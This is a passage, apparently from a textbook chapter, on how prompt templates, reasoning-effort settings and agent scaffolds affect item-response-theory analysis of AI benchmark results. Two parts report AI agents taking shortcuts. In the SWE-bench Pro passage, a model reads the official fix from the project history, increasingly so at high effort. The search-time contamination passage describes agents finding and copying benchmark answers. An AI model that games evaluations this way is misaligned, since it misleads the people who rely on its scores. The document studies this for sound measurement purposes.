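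Prompt choice matters less where models make the same errors. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under several prompting strategies, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model, prompt or both reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error.

### PromptEval: one model as many test-takers

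Testing a model under 100 templates takes 100 times as much computation as testing it under one. PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues, estimates the whole spread of scores from a small part of that work. It builds a table for a single base model, with a row for each template and a column for each question, so the templates take the place of test-takers.

The evaluator first decides how many cells of the table to fill, then picks them one at a time. For each cell, the evaluator takes a template with the fewest runs so far and, from the questions not yet run with that template, chooses one of the least used. This spreads the runs evenly across templates and questions.

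The next step is to fit an IRT model to the filled cells. The simplest version is the Rasch model, σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where θᵢ now measures how well the base model does under template i, and βⱼ how hard question j is for that model. With 200 runs spread over 100 templates, each template is tested on only two questions, so its raw average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The Rasch model adjusts for how hard those two questions were, but two answers are still little evidence. A more elaborate version predicts θᵢ from a numerical summary of the template's text, so results from one template help estimate θ for similarly worded ones.

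PromptEval then uses the fitted model to fill in the blank cells. If the evaluator has tried template i on a share λᵢ of the questions, its estimated score is

Ŝᵢ = λᵢ × (average of the observed answers) + (1 − λᵢ) × (average predicted success on the rest)

Sorting these estimates gives the distribution of performance across templates. Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

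Polo and colleagues checked the method against complete tables for three benchmarks, with between 100 and 259 templates per task. With 200 runs, which filled about 1% of a table, even the simple Rasch version estimated the distribution much better than raw averages did. That was usually enough for an accurate median, but the extremes required more runs. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they estimated that good estimates for 100 templates take as many runs as two to four ordinary single-template evaluations.

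PromptEval was also applied to the instructions given to a judge model that scored the answers of four other models. With 2% of the 80,500 possible judgements, raw averages missed the true distribution of scores by an average of 6.5 to 7.7 points. PromptEval's Rasch version missed by 1.7 to 3.1 points, and the version that used the templates' text missed by 1.2 to 1.4.

The method's advantage over raw averages shrinks when there are only 20 templates. Its formula has no term for a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others, and the proof that its estimates converge on the true values assumes the formula is correct. The estimated spread describes only the templates the evaluator supplies.

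Polo and colleagues' full MMLU data cover 15 open models. Averaged over all subjects, the choice of template made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Much of that gap could be chance, as with the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds. If 100 templates were equally good, but switching between any two changed whether the model was right on 10% of 250 questions, the best and worst would still differ by about 7 points on average. Polo and colleagues also found no templates that consistently suited all the models, so evaluators can't solve the problem by agreeing to use the best one.

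PromptEval is right to treat templates as separate test-takers because its purpose is to describe how one model's score varies between templates. The table contains no other model, so a hundred rows don't give this one undue weight. The model's stable peculiarities don't distort the result either. If one of them makes the model fail a question, that question gets a high βⱼ, which is only meant to describe difficulty for this model.

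The same rows would mislead in a table of many models. Suppose that 16 of 20 other models answer a question correctly and model X fails it under every template. With one row for X, the success rate is 16 out of 21, or 76%. With 100 rows for X, it is 16 out of 120, or 13%. An easy question would look hard because one model fails it, and the analyst would judge the other 20 models on a scale that mostly reflects X.

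### Low and high reasoning effort

Effort settings usually run from "none" or "minimal" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "extra-high" or "max". Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) gives GPT-5 an index score of 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. Most of the gain came from moving from minimal to low effort. The high setting used 23 times as many tokens as the minimal one.

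*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on mathematics problems (AIME 2026), GPQA Diamond and command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). It kept the prompts fixed and, for the command-line tasks, the scaffold too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. The top effort setting is extra-high for the two GPT-5.6 models and max for Inkling.

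| Model and benchmark | None | Low | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA | 64.0 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Inkling, AIME | 25.7 | 77.7 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
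| Inkling, GPQA | 67.4 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

On AIME, Luna's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings differ by 71 points, while Luna and Sol differ by 3 points when both run at extra-high. Luna at extra-high matches Sol at low on AIME and comes within a point of it on GPQA, although Luna is a much cheaper model. If a ranking doesn't fix the effort setting, the two models' relative positions could therefore vary widely.

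The size of the effect also depends on the test. Converted to log-odds, Luna's gain from no reasoning effort to extra-high effort is about 4.5 logits on AIME, 1.6 on GPQA and 1.3 on Terminal-Bench. This conversion is crude, because a benchmark with a wide range of difficulties shows a smaller shift for the same change in ability. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that effort adds the same amount of ability on every test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a single set of weights. More effort raised accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6% on a hard mathematics benchmark, but in coding scaffolds it reliably produced longer runs and was only loosely related to success.

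The effect of reasoning effort also differs between models. In a maze test in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes without reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium, while the Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Each score is based on 200 questions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Gemini's drop. CaveBench's results for each type of apparatus are based on ten trials, which are too few to interpret a drop from 70% to 50%.

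Gains from more reasoning effort don't always level off at the highest settings. On the data-analysis tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), moving from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models. Several other models scored slightly lower at higher settings, but the drops were within the margin of error.

### One model or several products?

An effort setting can be considered a variant of a model because the weights stay the same. Users can change the setting from one request to the next, and in some models it is little more than a prompt. Sun and colleagues note that the developers of gpt-oss trained it to follow effort keywords in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting its reasoning. Two settings of one model also share whatever the model learned in training, so they are not independent test-takers.

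Models fail some tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Sun and colleagues repeated runs on a different coding benchmark and found that such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The losses are therefore weak evidence that each effort setting is better at particular tasks.

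For a buyer, though, the settings can differ enough in cost and score to be different products. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. Dubach, in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.18 per test task at low effort and $0.95 at max, with index scores of 51 and 61. The lowest setting isn't always the cheapest. On tasks Luna solved at every setting, it made about four times as many calls without reasoning as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

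The settings can also change a model's behaviour. On 44 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at extra-high. The project history in these tasks contained the official fix, which Sol read in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Forty-four tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from effort, but much of the original gain probably came from reading the fix.

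Published rankings sometimes list a model's settings separately and sometimes show only its best result. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists six settings of GPT-6.1 Terra as separate model evaluations and anchors the scale of one benchmark to GPT-5.5 at medium effort. In *AI Trends*, however, Artificial Analysis charts only each model's highest-scoring setting on its IRT-based Progress Index. Epoch AI likewise keeps a model's best score on each benchmark.

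An analyst who gives each setting its own row also has to check that different labels refer to different settings. *Argo-Bench* found that Kimi K3 treats "medium" as "high", while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat "extra-high" as "high". Separate rows for those labels would count repeated runs of one configuration as different test-takers.

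## Does a new scaffold make a new test-taker or a new test?

Psychometricians had to decide how to analyze repeated tests of one person long before anyone tested AI models. In rehabilitation medicine, for example, clinicians rate a patient on admission and again on discharge. An analyst can treat the second record as a second test-taker or the second round of questions as a second set of items. Analysts face the same choice when they test a base model under two scaffolds. The methods carry over well from patients to models, but some of the arguments for them don't, because a model's weights, unlike a patient, stay the same between tests.

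### Stacking and racking

Benjamin Wright, a psychometrician at the University of Chicago, illustrated the two layouts with data from 500 stroke patients. Each patient was rated at admission and again at discharge on the Functional Independence Measure, an 18-item scale of everyday abilities.

*Stacking* places the discharge records underneath the admission records. The table then has 1,000 rows and 18 columns, and each patient gets two ability estimates on the same scale. Patients gained 0.75 logits on average, which would raise a 50% chance of success on a yes-or-no item to 68%. Some gained more than 2 logits, and a few declined.

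*Racking* places the two sets of ratings side by side, in 500 rows and 36 columns, so each patient has one ability and each item has two difficulties. Between admission and discharge, the movement items became 0.75 logits easier and the mental-function items only 0.35. Racking is therefore used to find which activities became easier, and stacking to find which patients improved.

Both layouts are legitimate because the Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − β. Raising a patient's ability by 0.75 predicts the same ratings as lowering every item's difficulty by 0.75, so no data can show whether a uniform gain came from a change in the person or in the test. But a single rise in ability can't explain an uneven gain, such as movement improving by 0.40 logits more than mental functions did.

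Wright also advised anchoring when one occasion matters more than the other, which means estimating the item difficulties on the more important occasion and holding them fixed when scoring the other. The more important occasion is usually admission in health care, when doctors choose a treatment, and the final test in education.

### Are two records of one person independent?

Stacking appears to break the assumption of local independence. A patient with a bad hip may find stairs unexpectedly hard on both occasions, so the first rating helps predict the second even after accounting for the patient's ability each time.

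Wright replied that patients change between admission and discharge, so their two records are less alike than they seem. Wright also replied that all datasets contain dependence. For example, two patients with the same diagnosis may resemble each other on admission more than either resembles themselves at discharge. The second reply shows that dependence is common, but not that it is harmless.

Chien (2008), in *Repeated Measure Designs (Time Series) and Rasch*, argues that critics who reject the Rasch model for repeated tests often analyse total scores instead, but a total adequately summarises a person's answers only if those answers fit the Rasch model. Anyone who doubts the model should therefore doubt the totals too. This is a fair reply to someone who simply compares average totals, but it doesn't address the link between the two occasions. A conventional repeated-measures analysis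 includes that link, while an analysis of a stacked table ignores it by treating 1,000 records as 1,000 people.

Chien adds that overly predictable data rarely distort the measures, because the extra answers are redundant. Such data do affect how precise the measures look. Tennant and Küçükdeveci (2023), in *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice*, warn that dependence between items inflates reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences. Duplicate records similarly make the item difficulties look more certain than they are.

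Longitudinal IRT models give person i an ability θᵢ₁ at the first test and θᵢ₂ at the second, keep the item difficulties the same on both occasions, and estimate how strongly the two abilities correlate across people. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 on each occasion and a correlation of 0.8, individual changes have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63, compared with 1.41 if the two abilities were uncorrelated. The basic version links only the overall abilities, so it has no term for something like a bad hip that makes one particular item hard for a person on both occasions.

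### Calibrating on one record per person

Wright and Chien both recommend a simpler remedy, which keeps repeated records from influencing the item difficulties. Trudy Mallinson of the University of Southern California later set it out in full:

1. Draw one record at random for each person, so that every time point is about equally represented.
2. Estimate the item difficulties from these records alone.
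3. Anchor the difficulties at those values.
4. Score every record against them, including the records left out of the draw.
5. Check whether any item was easier or harder at some time point than its anchored difficulty predicts.

After the third step, each record's ability estimate depends only on its own answers and the fixed difficulties. A person with five records no longer has more influence on the scale than a person with one.

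Sampling from all the time points also gives a wider range of abilities. Few stroke patients manage the hardest activities on admission, and most manage the easiest ones by discharge. If everybody fails a yes-or-no item, the analyst cannot estimate a finite difficulty for it. Tennant and Küçükdeveci suggest merging admission and discharge samples for the same reason.

Mallinson tried the procedure on 459 older adults who had answered a 13-item survey at up to five time points. She compared the anchored results with an ordinary stacked analysis of all 1,527 records. For the ten adults whose results she plotted, the two methods differed by much less than the standard errors, which were 0.3 logits or more.

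Dependence between records from the same person mattered little in that dataset, but the conditions were favourable. The adults had an average of 3.3 records each and at most five, so no individual could dominate the item difficulty estimates. All 13 items also fitted the Rasch model. A table of AI models may be less balanced, with one row for some models and dozens for others.

### Models in place of patients

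In the AI version of this procedure, base models replace patients, scaffolds replace time points, and tasks replace survey questions. If 20 models each attempt 100 tasks under three scaffolds, stacking gives 60 rows and 100 columns, with an ability for each pairing of model and scaffold. Racking gives 20 rows and 300 columns, with a difficulty for each pairing of task and scaffold.

The case for stacking is stronger here than it was for the stroke patients, because evaluators of AI usually have many tasks and few models, while rehabilitation researchers have many patients and few items. An ability or difficulty estimated from n answers has a standard error of at least 2/√n logits. Each ability in the stacked table is estimated from 100 answers, so its standard error is at least 0.2, compared with at least 0.45 for each difficulty in the racked table, which is estimated from only 20.

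Calibration works in the same way. Ge and colleagues have Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 38 models in 112 pairings of model and scaffold. An analyst would draw one pairing for each model, estimate the task difficulties from those 38 rows, anchor them, and then score all 112 pairings. The standard errors of the difficulties would be at least 0.32 logits. Treating all 112 pairings as separate test-takers would reduce the apparent minimum to 0.19, which is too low if variants of one model share its peculiarities. Repeating the draw many times would show how much the difficulties depend on which variants are drawn.

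Mallinson's equal representation of time points is harder to achieve. Most scaffolds in such a table have run with only a few of the models, and a developer's own scaffold may have run only with that developer's models. Wright's alternative of calibrating on one important occasion may work better. Terminal-Bench's creators ran all their models under Terminus 2, so an analyst could estimate task difficulties from those runs and score the other scaffolds against them. However, a task that no model solves under Terminus 2 would have no finite difficulty estimate, even if several models solve it under other scaffolds.

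### Fixed weights and chosen scaffolds

In racking, the analyst imagines that the patient stayed the same while the stairs became easier to climb. An AI model actually does stay the same, because its weights are identical under both scaffolds.

Wright's first reply to the charge of dependence therefore fails for models, because only the test-taker's surroundings have changed. Variants of one model probably share its peculiarities, as Rivera and colleagues' fingerprints suggest. But unlike clinicians, evaluators can run a model under both scaffolds in any order, without practice or recovery affecting the second test, and repeat each run to measure the noise.

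One can equally well say that a new scaffold changes the system rather than the test. Vats and Golev argue that coding agents should be compared as pairs of scaffold and model. They point to the burden on the person supervising the agent, who has to sit through turns in which it neither edits a file nor issues a new command. For the supervisor, then, the same model with a new scaffold counts as a new test-taker.

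A second difference is that AI developers can try several scaffolds, look at the scores and publish the best, whereas a hospital rates patients on discharge whether or not they have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that developers' own coding scores consistently exceed the best open-source results. It attributes a gap of 2–4% among Claude and Gemini models to choices such as prompt design and selecting among candidate answers. The survey bases this explanation on published scores, not on a controlled experiment. CAIS also found an exception, in which Claude Opus 4.6 did better under a bare scaffold than in Anthropic's report.

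Sampling published records at random can't correct for this selection, because the weaker variants aren't among them. Developers may also revise a scaffold after studying particular failures, which would concentrate the gains on certain tasks.

### Do scaffolds help all tasks equally?

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) offers some evidence that a scaffold doesn't simply raise a model's ability. It compared small models under optimised scaffolds with stronger references, such as a larger model from the same family. On easy questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an optimised scaffold matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter version. On hard questions it never beat the larger model, however many attempts both had. If the scaffold had simply raised the small model's ability to the larger one's level, the two should have performed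 equally on hard questions too. Part of the pattern could still be a ceiling effect, since two models that solve nearly all the easy questions will look equal.

Results on the hardest items are also difficult to interpret. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Qwen 3.5 27B attempted 800 planning items directly and again in an agent scaffold where it could write its working into files. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.6%, but it still solved only 1.0% of the hardest quarter. This result can't distinguish a uniform gain from an uneven one, because the overall gain is only about 0.23 logits. A uniform gain of that size would raise a success rate of 0.8% to 1.0%, which is less than half an extra success on the 200 hardest items.

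*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve scaffolds, measures this unevenness by correlating different scaffolds' scores on each task with their average scores on all other tasks. It favours tasks with high correlations. This suits its purpose, but the resulting benchmark will show larger scaffold effects than an ordinary selection of tasks would.

### Scaffolds that do the tested step

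When a scaffold alters the item itself, uneven gains have an obvious cause. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain that a bare model and an agent can differ in their inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing. They criticize safety tests that ask a bare model what it would do in a described situation. These tests rely on "scaffold-generalization", the assumption that the answers carry over to agents built on the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider this assumption unsupported, but concede that their evidence against it is preliminary.

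The clearest change occurs when the scaffold performs the step that the item was meant to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. It has to fetch every page, retry after faults, remove duplicates, drop rows of totals and submit the cleaned records. They compared three levels of scaffolding:

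| Level | What the scaffold does | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Every critical step | Fills slots in a template | Seven models submit identical, perfect records |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a fault | Models never skip in 120 runs and retrieve about 83% of records |
| L2 | None of these steps | Everything, including submission | Scores range from 0.000 to 1.000 |

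The L0 and L2 results come from one duplicate-removal task, with five runs per model at each level. The score, F1, is 1 only if the submission contains all the correct records and no wrong ones. At L2, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o fell to 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero.

In an IRT table, the L0 version of this task would be a column of 1s, which would not distinguish the models. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for Kimi and Claude. The original scoring program also checked form instead of content, and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Correcting only the scoring would not have separated the models, because every model's submission was identical under L0.

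L2 removes the help given at L0 and also requires the model to write out the whole set of records. Llama could retrieve rows but failed to submit them properly, so its zero reflects that failure as well as any poor decisions about faults and duplicates. The same task at L0 and L2 is better described as two items than as one item attempted by two test-takers.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that, in such cases, a score supports a claim about the model only if the scaffold leaves the model all the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, evaluators can return those decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

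They also tested three models under the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 0.267. With 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, that is a difference of four tasks, and they acknowledge that chance could produce changes of similar size.

Scaffolds differ greatly in how often their runs end in an answer. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared scaffolds on medical tasks and found that this rate differed by as much as 54 percentage points for one model. On questions that the model answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Those questions may be easier than average, which would shrink the differences. Still, a table that records both wrong and missing answers as 0 combines a scaffold's effect on whether the model submits an answer with its effect on whether that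 answer is correct.

### Search tools and other aids

Giving a model a tool can change what an item measures, even if the item's wording stays the same. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions meant to measure what a model has stored in its weights, and it requires the model to answer without tools. If the model has a search engine, the same questions test whether it can find and read a suitable page.

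Search can also lead an agent to the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. In the mildest, the search results reveal the benchmark's name or question identifiers. In the next, the agent finds benchmark material that gives context for the question and narrows the search. In the worst, it finds the question together with its answer, and can copy the answer instead of reasoning. How often contamination happens varies from item to item, depending on what people have posted online.

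Adding a tool doesn't always change what an item measures. *EngTrace* (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini access to a code interpreter for engineering problems, to test whether arithmetic was limiting their scores. Neither score changed by more than the margin the researchers had set. The effect of a tool on what an item measures depends on whether the tool supplies something the item was testing, so an analyst can't determine it from a list of the scaffold's features.

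### Scaffolds that change the question's format

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe when the questions were asked directly, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Under a map-reduce scaffold, the share fell to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

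The map-reduce scaffold breaks a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a worker), and combines the replies. Most of the benchmark questions are multiple-choice, but the workers rarely received the options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained option markers when they reached the splitting step. Markers appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, and a final call then had to match their replies to the options.

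Gringras restored the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on bias and common misconceptions:

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

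For four of the five models, much of the apparent loss of safety seems to come from a change in the question. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options. Llama's loss must have another cause or be partly due to chance.

A separate experiment with 220 matched items shows how much question format can matter without this scaffold. Compared with multiple-choice versions, open-ended versions raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 percentage points on questions about sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and by 4.8 points on questions about social bias. On MMLU, they lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. These gaps include any effect of the different marking methods, since a language model judged the open-ended answers and a fixed rule marked the multiple-choice ones.

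The effect of format also varied between models. On the sycophancy items, Opus went from 42.1% to 75.0% while GPT-5.2 went from 57.1% to 60.0%, which reversed their ranking. The map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. No single adjustment to an item's difficulty can describe both changes. Racking the data would show the average shift for each item but not this difference between models.

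The scaffold with a critic left the questions intact and changed the pooled score by less than a point, but it altered what some items measured. In the bias benchmark, some passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown", while other passages do give the answer. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the first kind and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the second, a gain of about 0.8 and a loss of about 1.0 in log-odds. A single change in ability can't raise accuracy on one set of items and lower it on the other. One explanation is that a critic looking for bias pushes the model towards "unknown" whether or not the passage gives the answer.

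### Detecting a changed item

Psychometricians call this pattern *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success on it because they belong to different groups. Examiners check for DIF to find questions that are unfair to, say, pupils taking a test in translation.

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) compares test-takers only after matching them on ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied this method to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that models should refuse. Closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open models passed 50.7%. This gap is not DIF, because closed models may be better at refusing overall. DIF would mean that a closed and an open model with the same overall refusal ability had different chances of refusing a particular request.

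For scaffolds, the groups are the runs under scaffold A and the runs under scaffold B. If the same models appear in both, the groups can't differ in model weights. The analyst fits the Rasch model to each group separately, setting the models' average ability to zero each time. The analyst then chooses *anchor items*, tasks on which the scaffold should have no effect beyond its general effect on performance, and shifts B's scale until the anchors have the same average difficulty as under A. Any difference in difficulty that remains for another task is its DIF.

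In this invented example, scaffold B adds a search tool:

| Task | Difficulty under A | Difficulty under B | B after alignment | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor tasks, average | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repairing a program | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Recalling an obscure date | 1.2 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −2.3 |

The anchors became half a logit easier, which the analyst counts as a general gain for the system. A model of average ability recalls the date 23% of the time under A. The general gain alone would raise this to 33%, but the rate under B is 83%. Looking up the date is a different item from recalling it, while repairing the program is still much the same item.

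Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran a test of this kind with translations instead of scaffolds in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* About 100 models answered the same mathematics questions in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, Dhar and colleagues found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the mathematics items tested and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items, with average shifts of 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively. A change of presentation can therefore strongly affect particular items even when the intended content stays the same.

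Their choice of anchors affects how to read those percentages. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, so the items left to test were the less stable ones. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all mathematics items would have it. With scaffolds, it is safer to choose anchors based on what the software does, such as tasks in which the agent never uses the new tool. The data show only relative shifts in difficulty, so the same results could mean that search questions became easier or that all the other questions became harder, depending on which items are used as anchors.

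The small number of models is a greater obstacle. With 100 models in each group, a shift in an item's difficulty has to be at least 0.55 logits to be statistically significant, before any correction for testing many items. With ten models, the shift has to be about 1.75 logits, enough to raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 85%. Most controlled scaffold experiments have fewer than ten. Analysts can still test for DIF in groups of similar items, as in the comparison of the two kinds of bias question, provided they define the groups before seeing the results.

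If only some tasks show DIF, an analyst can combine the two layouts. Each variant keeps its own row, as in stacking, but each affected task gets a separate column for each scaffold, as in racking. The unaffected tasks serve as anchors that place all variants on a common scale, so the ability estimates remain comparable. If too few tasks keep their relative difficulty to serve as anchors, the scaffolds have produced two different tests, and the difference between their scores no longer measures a difference in ability.

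## What goes wrong when every variant is counted as a separate test-taker?

Most tables of agent results already list variants of the same model as separate rows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists the table sizes of 84 benchmarks. In the agent benchmarks, each row pairs a model with a scaffold, with 134 rows for SWE-bench Verified and 128 for Terminal-Bench. Several rows can share a base model, but standard IRT software treats them all as unrelated test-takers.

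### Shared peculiarities

Suppose that base model X never learned to use a certain command-line tool. It will fail the tasks that need the tool under scaffolds A, B and C, however well it does elsewhere. We can describe this by adding a term to the Rasch model:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − β + u

Here u is the base model's unexpected strength (positive) or weakness (negative) on that task. X's variants may differ in ability θ, but they share much of u. The ordinary Rasch model has no u, so an analyst who fits it counts three failures from one cause as three separate pieces of evidence that the task is hard.

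Even though the model remembers nothing from one run to the next, its variants are not independent, because they share the same weights. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a similar point about items. Paraphrased questions can violate local independence, even for a model with no memory of the earlier ones, because of what the questions have in common.

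### How many independent rows?

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results of two variants of one model on the same task. If n rows contain m variants of each model, they carry about as much information about the task as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rows. This is the *effective sample size*. The denominator is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It comes from the variance of an average. The average of m independent results, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m, and a correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

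With 20 models under three scaffolds each and ρ = 0.8, the 60 rows carry as much information as 60/2.6, or about 23, independent rows. Treating all 60 as independent makes the standard errors of the task difficulties too small by a factor of 1.6, so the smallest possible standard error appears to be 0.26 logits instead of 0.42. Adding more variants of the same models adds little information. With 100 variants of each model, the table would have 2,000 rows but only as much information as about 25 independent ones.

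On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, changing the model flipped 26% of results and changing the scaffold flipped 13%, which allows a rough estimate of ρ. If different models succeed or fail independently on a given task, ρ is about 1 − 13/26 = 0.5, and the 60 rows are worth 30 independent ones. Identical reruns flipped as many results as a new scaffold did, so chance accounts for much of the difference between variants. Averaging several runs of each variant would remove some of this chance variation and raise ρ. But the 0.5 includes differences in overall ability, which IRT takes into account, so the correlation that remains in an IRT analysis could be lower.

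Even a weak correlation makes the effective sample much smaller when many results share a source. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy. The responses came from only 350 prompts, each used about 25 times, so they were clustered by prompt rather than by model. The correlation within a prompt was 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15, so the 8,830 responses held about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Keough warns that the study's confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

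Dependence has the opposite effect on comparisons within a model, because the shared peculiarities cancel when an analyst compares X under scaffold A with X under scaffold B. With ρ = 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated rows, and its standard error is less than half. Treating all rows as independent therefore overstates the precision of the task difficulty estimates and understates the precision of comparisons between X's scaffolds.

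### One model with many variants

In the example of 20 models under three scaffolds, every model has the same weight. Real tables are rarely this balanced, because popular models tend to be run in more scaffolds. Suppose one model, X, has 12 variants and 19 other models have one each. X then fills 12 of 31 rows, or 39%. If 10 of the other models solve a task that X always fails, the pass rate is 50% with one row per model and 32% with all 31 rows. The task looks 0.74 logits harder because X's failure is counted 12 times.

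When models have different numbers of variants, the effective sample size is n² divided by the sum of mᵢ + mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)ρ over all models, where mᵢ is the number of variants of model i. The table compares the two examples, each with 20 base models.

| ρ | Three variants of each model (60 rows) | Twelve variants of one model (31 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 |
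| 0.8 | 23 | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 |

At ρ = 0.8, the 31 rows give the analyst only as much information about the tasks as 7 independent rows would. The analyst would learn more by deleting 11 of X's rows, which would leave 20 independent ones.

IRT corrects part of this problem. If X is a weak model, the fit predicts that it will fail most tasks, so its failures are weak evidence about any particular task. But low ability can't explain failures by an average or strong model. The next table shows the estimated difficulty of the same task, assuming that the 19 other models all have an ability of zero and that the analyst knows every model's ability from other tasks.

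| X's ability (logits) | Difficulty with one row for X | Difficulty with 12 rows for X | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 1.6 |

The raw pass rate falls from 50% to 32% in all three cases. IRT removes most of the distortion when X is weak and none of it when X is average, but makes it worse when X is strong. The last case matters because evaluators probably try leading models in the most scaffolds.

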